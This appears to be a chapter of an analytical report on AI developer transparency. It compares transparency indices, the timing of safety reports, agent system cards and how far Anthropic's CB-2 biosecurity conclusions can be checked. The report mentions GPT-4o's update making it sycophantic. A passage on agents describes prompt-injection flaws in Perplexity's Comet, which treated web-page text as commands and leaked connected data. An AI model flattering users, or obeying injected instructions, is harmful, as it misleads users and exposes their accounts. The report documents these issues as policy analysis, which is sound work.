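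*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Wan and colleagues at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports average transparency scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. This December 2025 edition is the latest listed on the index's page. Wan and colleagues expect the 2026 edition to show more openness about training data, because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of it.

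| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Who wrote the initial report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | The company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | The company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | The company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | The index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | The company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | The company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | The company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | The index team |
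| Meta | 31 | −29 | The company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | The index team |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | The index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | The index team |
| xAI | 14 | New | The index team |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It satisfied all 34 indicators on what goes into a model, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none.

### Why the fall from 58 to 41 is not like for like

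The two averages cover different companies, which answered different questions and supplied their information in different ways, so the 17-point drop in one year may not mean that the industry became less open.

Much of the drop came from a change in which companies were included. Judging by the changes in the table, the average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points, from about 55 to 49. The four companies added in 2025 averaged 21.5.

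The indicators changed even more. Of the 100 in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and only nine stayed the same. The team made some indicators harder to meet because companies had been earning points for useless answers. For example, a developer could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities that it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of training. The team made other indicators easier. Developers now have to name only their top five sources of each kind of data, for instance, rather than all of them.

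The team has changed how it gathers information twice. In 2023 it searched for public documents itself and let companies contest the scores. In 2024 it asked companies to report on their own practices, and their reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of that year's rise in scores was therefore a real gain in openness, brought about by the index.

In 2025, seven of the 23 companies the team contacted agreed to write a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before. One company that declined said it does not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. A third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

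The team wrote reports for six companies that had not submitted their own. Those six averaged 25 points, while the seven that wrote their own averaged 54. A company can include unpublished facts in its report, while the team can use only what it finds. But secretive companies may also be the ones that decline to take part. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators of inherently public information, such as terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports satisfied an average of 4.6 of these, and the others 3.5, so some of the gap probably reflects real differences between the companies.

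Anthropic and Mistral both wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. This may have lowered their scores, though Anthropic commented at length on the team's draft.

For these reasons, the average is weak evidence that developers became more secretive in 2025. Specific facts that a company published one year and withheld the next are much better evidence.

### Information that companies stopped publishing

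In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its flagship model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. It also disclosed the training's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025, it disclosed none of these figures for its new flagship and referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes.

OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power in 2024, but did not name a supplier in 2025. It also became less open about how it enforces its rules for users. OpenAI explained in the GPT-4 system card that it used human reviewers and automated systems to detect misuse, and that it warned, suspended or banned repeat offenders. Wan and colleagues found that the system card for o3, a later model, contained much less detail about enforcement.

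Meta published the categories of harmful content that it trained Llama 2 to avoid. For Llama 4, it published neither these categories nor a technical report. It also stopped reporting how many chips it used. In 2024 it reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but in 2025 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use, 7.38 million. The hours are more useful for some purposes, such as estimating the total computing power.

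In 2024, Amazon explained how it numbers new versions of its models and warns customers about them. In 2025, it said that it does not publicly disclose this information for Nova.

Companies gave reasons for some of these gaps. Google did not publish the computing power it had used for Gemini 2.5 because, it said, rivals or attackers could combine the figure with other details to work out its methods. It said it withheld details of its training data partly because someone who knew the sources could plant harmful material in them. On environmental impact, it pointed out that the industry has no standard reporting method. Anthropic used the same sentence about competition and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. That sentence could apply to almost anything a company preferred not to disclose, so it is harder to assess than Google's more specific reasons.

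Disclosure also improved, notably on the security of model weights. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose measures against theft, and Wan and colleagues report that the index led some of them to do so. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The figure is hard to compare with Wang and colleagues' result from a year earlier because the two studies cover different companies and the later one uses one indicator instead of three.

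### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute relies much more on judgement. For its Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies and 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents as well as news reports and safety tests by outside researchers, which Wang and colleagues had excluded. They also sent each company a 35-question survey on subjects such as whistleblower protection and the independence of outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. xAI did not, although it had replied in earlier years.

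The Institute then gave the evidence to seven experts in AI research and governance. Each graded the companies from A to F in the areas he or she knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the Institute averaged the grades. Readers can see the evidence and the final grades, but the individual grades are confidential. Readers who disagree with a grade cannot find out which evidence determined it.

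Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades cover safety practices in general, including how models perform on safety tests and whether each company has a plan for controlling much more powerful systems.

The grades for information sharing bear more directly on disclosure. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−. Each of the three leading companies received its best grade of the six areas in information sharing. The reviewers evidently rated how much these companies disclose above how well they manage the risks.

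But not all of the ten indicators behind these grades concern disclosure. Some plainly do, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives a model before a conversation begins. Others concern a company's politics, including how it lobbies on safety laws and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. A developer could publish every document the reviewers want and still lose marks for opposing a law. Since the indicators have no fixed weights, nobody outside the panel can tell how much a company's politics affect its grade.

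### OpenAI on three scoring sheets

The three comparisons give very different impressions of OpenAI.

| Comparison | What it covers | Date of the evidence | OpenAI's result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that a company kept the White House commitments | To 31 December 2024 | 83% | 1st of 16 |
| Transparency Index (Wan and colleagues) | Public information on how a company makes, tests and distributes its flagship | Company reports of mid-2025, with later corrections | 35% | 7th of 13 |
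| Future of Life Institute, information sharing | Technical openness, voluntary cooperation, incident reporting and policy positions | To 3 June 2026 | B− | Joint 2nd of 9 |

OpenAI's score on the Transparency Index in the middle of 2025 was less than half its score on the White House commitments at the end of 2024. This is mainly because the commitments do not cover the facts that OpenAI guards most closely, not because its transparency fell by that much. On the Index, it satisfied at most three of the 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, and about half of the remaining 66. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage.

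The scoring sheets also differ in the areas they both cover. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI points for training workers and for supporting research on society's greatest challenges, neither of which concerns transparency about a model. They also accepted any sufficient document, whereas the index team often requires specific details, such as the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat a test.

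The Institute's grade also draws on another year of evidence, a survey that OpenAI answered, and a panel's opinions. Because the grade is a B− and not a percentage, readers cannot use it to tell which of the other two figures is more accurate.

IBM showed the opposite pattern to OpenAI. It came first on the Transparency Index but seventh in the White House study, with 53%, partly because Wang and colleagues found no evidence of red-teaming that met their standard.

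Results can also vary between models from the same company. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes 21 transparency questions drawn from the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act. The 39 models averaged 64%. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models scored 31 points out of 42, or 74%, more than double what OpenAI scored on the Transparency Index for o3. OpenAI had already chosen to be more open about the GPT-OSS models by releasing their weights, which it did not do for o3. A transparency score therefore means little without the names of the model and the scoring sheet.

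### Do the scores reward paperwork?

Companies can raise their scores by writing better documents, without making anything safer. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend considerably on the effort companies put into their reports. In 2025 the team supplied sample answers, and IBM followed their format almost throughout. A developer could also earn a point without disclosing a figure if it explained that it lacked the figure and named the company that had it. It could generally earn the point, too, by showing that a contract prevented it from publishing the information.

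The White House study has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues credited companies for constructive steps even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

So a high score is poor evidence of safety. A reader can conclude from IBM's 95 that IBM has explained in detail how it built Granite 3.3, but not that the model is less dangerous than one from OpenAI.

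The objection is weaker when a company promised to publish documents. If it agreed to publish the results of its adversarial tests, counting published results is the right way to check whether it did. It might still publish something too vague to use, and the index team's stricter indicators are a reasonable response to that risk.

Reviewers with more discretion can consider what a company does as well as what its documents say. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well as written, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to disparage the company. A yes-or-no indicator of whether a policy exists would miss this. But another panel might weigh the same facts differently, whereas anyone can recheck a yes-or-no score against the document.

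### Do they penalise companies that act without publishing?

A company that keeps its promises without publicly documenting how will score badly in Wang and colleagues' assessment, because 23 of the 30 indicators concern things the company had not promised to document.

Researchers also overlook documents. For the six companies that did not write their own reports in 2025, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found relevant information the team had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information the team had found on eight. Not every find would have changed a score, and the agent also returned irrelevant material that only an expert could rule out. But Wang and colleagues had no replies from companies to correct such oversights, so some of their zeros are probably mistakes.

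Wang and colleagues defend their scoring by pointing out that the companies made the promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. At least one company also satisfied each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others probably could too. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its voluntary commitments beside what it has done about each, but they do not treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept them all. Any company that thinks its zeros are unfair could publish a similar page.

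A zero should therefore count for more on some indicators than on others. A company that promised to publish test results should have to explain itself if nobody can find them. But if it promised to protect its model weights and has published nothing about that, outsiders have no evidence either way, and the zero should not lower their opinion of its security by much.

Chinese developers may be at a particular disadvantage. Wan and colleagues, who work in the United States, concede that Chinese companies may answer to their government through channels that the index does not cover. A Chinese-speaking member of the team did an extra search for Alibaba and DeepSeek documents to reduce the risk of missing any. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation for a similar reason.

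The Institute's survey addresses this problem most directly, because companies can use it to describe practices they have not written about elsewhere, and the Institute publishes the replies. Four of the nine companies did not answer in 2026. The Institute states that it cannot independently verify the claims of the five that did and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

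## Does every model get a safety report, and on time?

A company can get a high transparency score for one excellent report on its flagship model, even if it releases five other models without reports. But people use individual models, and the companies promised the White House a report on every significant release within scope. To check whether they kept that promise, outsiders have to examine each release.

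### Why the date of a report matters

Suppose a hospital wants a new model to summarise patients' records, and the developer publishes its safety report three weeks after releasing the model. Those three weeks are the disclosure lag, the time between an event, such as a release or an incident, and its public report. The hospital can wait, or it can sign a contract without knowing how the model did in tests. If it signs and the report then describes a serious weakness, the hospital will already have trained its staff on the system, and switching will cost more than declining the contract would have.

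Someone who opposes releasing the model at all is worse off, because they see the evidence only after the release. How much that matters depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A company can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own servers, or withdraw it, but if it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies other people have.

A developer that tests a model before deciding to release it has some results by launch, so it could publish a summary then and the full report later. Developers have a case for taking their time over the full report, since a rushed one may contain mistakes.

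Some critics want disclosure even before release. In the 2025 Transformer commentary *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that companies should tell the public about a new capability closer to when they notice it. Biosecurity experts and officials would then have longer to prepare.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

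In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety test results. Transformer complained that until then, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run any safety tests on the model, or whether the model had dangerous capabilities. Google itself said Gemini could reach a "critical capability level" for cybersecurity within months. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same year without a system card.

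Google's best defence is that the White House commitment sets no deadline. Transformer mentions this argument and concedes that Google may not technically have broken the commitment.

But the report is supposed to cover limitations that affect how people should use the model, and users need that information from the day they start using it. If that is the purpose of the promise, Google met its literal terms but left users without this information for several weeks. A promise to publish "at or before release" would have avoided the dispute.

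The lack of a deadline doesn't excuse OpenAI in the case of GPT-4.1, because it never published a report for that model. It could argue instead that the release was not "significant" or that the model was out of scope. Whether GPT-4.1 was in scope depends on whether the "current industry frontier" in the text means the frontier in July 2023 or at the time of release. On the first reading, it was in scope as long as it was more powerful than GPT-4, as its name suggests. On the second, it had to beat the best model on the market in 2025 to be in scope, which gives OpenAI a much stronger case.

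OpenAI's statement for the Paris summit leads to a similar argument because it covers system cards only for new frontier systems, and OpenAI decides whether GPT-4.1 was one.

So the wording doesn't establish a breach by either company, and the missing card doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the tests. But a developer that thinks a release is out of scope could briefly say so on launch day and name the earlier report it thinks still applies. Critics could then dispute the reason instead of guessing at it.

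### How recent flagships compare

OpenAI handled its 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, very differently. In August, while Astra was still unreleased, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. This is close to what Wildeford had asked for.

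Shortly before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to share more details of its safety, security and alignment testing "in the model’s system card at launch". Unlike the White House commitment, this promise specified both a document and a time. OpenAI kept to the time, with a system card that begins "Today, we are releasing GPT-6 Astra". It also published the same text separately as its *Safety overview*. The news agency AFP dates the start of the rollout to 3 September 2026.

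In the card, OpenAI also states that Astra is its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The card's timing doesn't show whether the published evidence is good enough for an outsider to check that conclusion.

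| Model | Release | Safety report | Disclosure lag | Dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | After release | Weeks | Not checked |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | No system card | Not applicable | No system card |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day | None | Yes, including a Critical rating for cybersecurity |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
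| Gemini 4 Argon | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Grok 4.7 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mistral Large 4 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

An entry of "not checked" is not evidence that a report is missing or late. Astra is also a poor guide to how developers handle ordinary releases. A company has strong reasons to report on time for the most capable model it has ever deployed broadly, especially after announcing in advance that the model might be dangerous. The same company released GPT-4.1, a less prominent model, without a card.

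### Nine Chinese developers and 857 releases

A count of every release avoids this bias towards flagships. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published one in October 2026 for nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). The result was available by launch for only nine (1.1%).

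The other 22 results came after launch, so these developers were usually late even when they published. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. For the remaining 13, the developer had apparently published something about safety, but no result that counted.

SemiAnalysis looked for safety disclosures in model cards, launch notes and technical reports. It counted a disclosure only if it contained a number or a substantive conclusion about a named model, on a subject such as harmful outputs, privacy, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It did not count general statements that a developer had trained a model to be safe or had evaluated it.

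This rule leaves out disclosures like DeepSeek's. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) points to a public document in which DeepSeek describes running safety evaluations and adversarial tests and building internal systems to manage risk. This may all be true, but a customer choosing between two DeepSeek models can't learn from it how either one did. SemiAnalysis itself cautions that finding no result doesn't prove a company ran no test.

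The rule also counts each size and version of a model as a separate release, and doesn't apply the main model's result to the others. A developer that tests and reports on only the largest of a model's six sizes would score 17%, while one that tests and reports on a model released in a single size would score 100%, although each published one report. Arab48 reports that SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies' safety by these percentages, because the companies name and count their versions differently.

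The strict rule makes sense because a small version of a model may refuse fewer harmful requests than the large one. But it makes the headline figure look worse than a count of model families would, by an amount that depends on how many releases each family has. If the average were five, the 857 releases would make up about 171 families, and at most 18% of them would have a result, assuming each of the 31 results came from a different family. If the average were ten, up to 36% of families would have a result, and up to about 10% would have had one by launch, so most families would still have no published result.

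Research models affect the share less. They account for 116 of the 857 releases, and few customers are likely to depend on them. If SemiAnalysis had left them out and all 31 results had belonged to the 741 product models, the share would have risen only to 4.2%.

The Indian Express notes that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, but doesn't report why. Without those figures, the count can't show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but a fair comparison would need to include every size, minor version and research model they have released since 2021. GPT-4.1 would probably lower OpenAI's share. The American share might still be much higher, but a list of well-known system cards isn't enough to calculate it.

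SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is a demanding test, since a developer that had published results on only one or two of those risks would also fail it. But early warning matters most for these risks. The finding also doesn't depend on how anyone counts variants, because it concerns the developers' most capable text models, which can't be excused as small variants.

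### Why a report on a model does not cover an agent

A customer may also use a product that works quite differently from the model its developer tested. An AI agent uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement, for example by browsing websites, editing files or sending messages. Many companies build agents on models they did not make, so the model's safety report and the customer's product come from different companies.

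*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept those that could make at least three tool calls on their own, handle general tasks and work with little set-up. They also required some sign of importance, such as heavy public interest or a developer worth at least $1 billion. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents.

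Only four of the 30 agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One passage of the paper gives the number as two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code, but the paper lists all four in its findings and discussion. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and there was no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty. Nine developers published capability results for their agents, often without any safety results.

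Suppose a system card shows that a model ignores 99% of malicious instructions hidden in text. A company builds a browser agent on the model, and over a year the agent visits 100 pages containing such instructions. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the agent follows at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The consequences depend on conditions the model's developer may never have tested, including which accounts the agent can use, whether it needs approval to make a payment, and what it retains from earlier pages.

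Attacks of this kind, called prompt injection, are a real problem for browser agents. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet, an agent from the AI search company Perplexity. In one, Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as a command. In another, attackers could use a web address to extract data from services the user had connected. Comet also works with very little human involvement once given a task. Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

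It is even harder to say who is responsible for HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents on OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't control how HubSpot directs the model, HubSpot can't foresee every use its customers will make of it, and the customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot had a security firm try to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. Even a perfect system card from OpenAI would not include them.

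OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent shows that a developer can report on the whole product. It includes jailbreaks, cyber capabilities, autonomy and compliance with usage policies. OpenAI was well placed to write the card because it makes both the model and the software around it. Perplexity and HubSpot would have to test their software with another company's model inside, but they could still publish the results.

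Most of the missing cards don't break a promise. Perplexity and HubSpot did not sign the White House commitments and were not among the original Seoul signatories. Companies that signed the White House commitments promised reports on new models, and they could argue that an agent built on an existing model is not a new model.

Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents, so they may have missed some documents. They also stopped collecting information at the end of 2025, and developers may have published cards for these agents since.

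### Previews, minor updates and internal models

Developers can also avoid or delay a report by labeling a release as something less than a full release. A company might open a model to everyone as a "preview" and promise the safety report for the finished version. The White House commitment covers "public releases", and a preview that anyone can use is public whatever the company calls it. If the company admits only a few chosen testers, the release isn't public in the ordinary sense, so the commitment probably doesn't apply yet.

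Many models are released in stages. OpenAI planned to make Astra broadly available but at first to let only a group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work, then to give defenders wider access. Each stage lets more people misuse the same model. A safety report published at launch is therefore on time for the first group of users, but may need an update before the next group gets access.

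Minor updates raise the opposite problem, because they change a model that people already use. The White House commitment covers only "significant" releases, so developers sensibly don't have to write a full report for every small correction. But the size of an update is a poor guide to its effects. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was already widely used, and made it sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's tests did not catch this before release. Transformer suggests outside experts might have caught it if OpenAI had been more open about its testing.

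Small changes also add up. Suppose a model solves 40% of the problems in a hacking test when its developer publishes the system card, and each of six updates adds three percentage points. No single update looks significant, but after all six the model solves 58% and the card still lists 40%. Developers could avoid this by comparing each update with the last version they reported on instead of the last one they released. When the difference is large enough, they could publish a short addendum, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.5.

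The White House promise does not cover models that a company uses only internally. The AI Agent Index excludes internal products and limited pre-releases, and SemiAnalysis counted public releases. Yet a model can do harm before its release, for example by breaking into other systems during a test. OpenAI evidently took this risk seriously with Astra, since it isolated the model more strictly and encrypted saved copies during development as well as deployment.

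OpenAI's August announcement shows that a developer can disclose a dangerous capability before the public has access to the model. Anthropic's standing promise to publish Risk Reports goes further, because the reports should also cover its riskier internal models, but Anthropic itself judges which models those are. Outsiders can list the public models that have no safety report, as SemiAnalysis did, but not internal models that the developer hasn't announced.

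## Can an outsider check the conclusions from the evidence published?

Even when a developer publishes a system card on launch day, readers may be unable to check its conclusions. A conclusion such as "this model does not need stronger safeguards" depends on many earlier choices, including what to test, which version of the model to test, and what score would be worrying. Readers have to take on trust any of these choices that the developer doesn't disclose.

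Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good example because it has more than 200 pages and a lot of detail on methods. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits in areas such as biology. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2, its threshold for helping to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

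### A checklist for reporting tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for what developers should publish about tests like these. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It has six parts:

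- **Relevance:** the danger that the test relates to, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with the model's answer
- **Construction:** the number of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how closely the graders agreed
- **Elicitation** (getting the model to perform at its best): the exact version, the safeguards in place, and the testers' techniques
- **Performance:** typical scores, the number of runs, and the statistical uncertainty
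- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or why a comparison with people isn't appropriate
- **Interpretation:** how the developer got from the results to its conclusion, what would have proved the conclusion wrong, how long it had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements

A developer could follow STREAM perfectly and still run a poor test, because the standard covers only reporting. But readers would be much more likely to notice that the test was poor.

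Small omissions can make a score hard to interpret. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a public biology benchmark, and replaced its multiple-choice format with open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't repeat it or compare o3's score with scores on the original unless OpenAI documents exactly what it changed.

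### The CB-2 threshold and its tests

A model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic published this definition in full but did not specify what results would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

The definition is recent. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, the earlier wording focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic describes the change as a clarification. But a model could greatly help such a team without replacing a world-leading specialist, so an outsider would want to know whether Mythos 5.1 also falls below the threshold under the old wording.

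It is harder to show that a model is below a threshold than above one. OpenAI could show that a model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity by pointing to well-protected systems the model had broken into on its own. To show that a model is below the threshold, a developer has to argue that its tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.

Nobody can test for CB-2 directly, since that would mean developing a weapon. Anthropic used several substitutes:

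- Experts and non-experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. The experts rated its help from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert).
- In a planning exercise, PhD-level biologists worked with specialists in using language models to protect a crop from an engineered fungus.
- The model studied RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, predicted the scores of other sequences, and designed new ones to score highly.
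- The model estimated which of 1,000 altered virus shells would assemble correctly. The shells came from a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy.

Anthropic describes the RNA and virus-shell tests as early indicators of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for such work. A poor score would therefore have been strong evidence that the model was below the threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored well on both tests, which leaves open whether it has reached the threshold.

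### Model version, settings and human baseline

Anthropic gives conflicting accounts of which version it tested. In a summary, it says all the evaluations used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Later, it says people in the red-teaming and planning exercises generally used an earlier version trained without the usual safeguards.

There was a good reason to test the earlier version, because testers learn little about what a model knows if it refuses to answer. But Anthropic based its conclusion on the model's weaknesses, which it suspects are somewhat worse in that version, so the tests may have made Mythos 5.1 look less capable than it is. Anthropic says similar weaknesses are easy to see in the final version and that the problem only modestly lowers its confidence in the conclusion. An outsider would need results for both versions on the same tasks to check this.

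Anthropic was more precise about the settings for the RNA test. It gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, and ran eight attempts. In another condition, the model got 24 hours, two million tokens, and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and it did better on every measure. Because Anthropic added the reports and the extra resources at the same time, readers can't tell how much the extra resources helped. Scores at several time and token limits, without the reports, would show whether two hours was enough to see what the model can do.

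The human baseline for this test came from 57 people tested since 2018 by Dyno Therapeutics, which helped Anthropic with the test. Anthropic describes them as the leading edge of the American labour market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. An outsider would also want to know how Dyno chose them and what software they had, because someone who took the test in 2018 had much weaker tools than someone who took it in 2026.

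The virus-shell test had no human baseline, so Anthropic compared the model with an existing protein-analysis program. In the red-teaming, the experts had to compare the model with their own idea of a world-leading specialist.

### From the results to "below threshold"

| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Does it suggest the model is below CB-2? |
|---|---|---|
| RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile of the human participants on design and the 90th on prediction | No |
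| Virus shells | Better than the protein program, using reasoning alone | No |
| Expert red-teaming | Median of 2 out of 4 from biologists; two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0 | Yes |
| Red-teaming by Anthropic's own science fellows | Plans only marginally feasible, with significant gaps | Yes |
| Planning exercise | Teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell them apart from the others | Unclear |

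The planning exercise comes closest to the definition of CB-2 because it tested whether generalists with a model can do the work of specialists. Frontier Design Group, Anthropic's partner on the exercise, concluded that the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise but that specialists kept a modest edge, and Anthropic agrees. Yet the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

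There were also too few teams to settle whether generalists with a model can replace specialists. Two teams had specialists and three did not. If expertise made no difference, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten, because each of the ten possible pairs of teams would be equally likely to finish there. So even the best possible result for the specialists would have been weak evidence that generalists with a model can't replace them.

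Anthropic's conclusion rests mainly on what people noticed when they worked with the model. The model rarely had original ideas, went along with poorly framed questions, sometimes misreported the findings of real papers, and produced impractical laboratory plans. Anthropic explains why each weakness would stop the model from replacing a rare expert, but doesn't report how many plans had a serious error or how often a non-specialist caught one. With those figures, readers could judge how far the model is from the threshold and whether the next model is closer.

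Mythos 5.1 may be close to the threshold. In June, Anthropic said its judgement about the threshold was "much less clear" for the previous model, Mythos 5, than for earlier models, and it says Mythos 5.1 is modestly more capable. It also acknowledges some uncertainty about the new judgement. As a precaution, it kept the stricter biology safeguards it introduced for Mythos 5, which makes a mistake about the threshold less dangerous.

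An outsider can conclude from what Anthropic published that its judgement is plausible, but can't tell whether another panel of experts would have reached it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, makes a similar complaint about the card for the next model. The post agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have put it above. It also doubts that Anthropic's method would give advance warning of a model that crosses the threshold, since each new model is only a little better than the last.

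In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic does commit to a number for another of its thresholds, which concerns models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI research. It expects a model that could replace the staff to score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test in which models diagnose engineering problems that its staff have already solved. Outsiders can't run CoBench because it uses Anthropic's private code and messages. But if a later model scores 90%, Anthropic will have to explain why it still thinks the model is below the threshold.

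Outsiders have a harder time checking whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic says it sees no sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI, but it redacted many of the relevant measurements from its public Risk Report of August 2026. thezvi disputes the equivalent finding for Mythos 5.2, citing an estimate from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerns a different internal model, so it doesn't refute the finding, but it is close enough to a doubling that the redacted measurements matter.

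### What a clean test result can show

Many safety claims take the form "the model never failed our test". How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. If a model fails at a rate *p* and each trial is independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. To find it, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

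*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 50 trials without a failure, this gives an upper bound of about 5.8% on the failure rate. The model may never fail, but a model that fails about one time in 17 would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 50 trials. With 300 trials without a failure, the bound falls to about 1%. For large numbers of trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound.

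Even a 1% failure rate is high for a widely used model. If people sent it a million harmful requests, it would comply with 10,000 of them. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A developer that reports a failure rate of "0%" without the number of trials therefore tells readers very little, which is why STREAM includes the number of runs and the uncertainty.

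The formula also applies to dangerous abilities. If a model fails all eight attempts to design a toxin, its success rate could still be as high as 31%, and someone who can try many times needs only one success.

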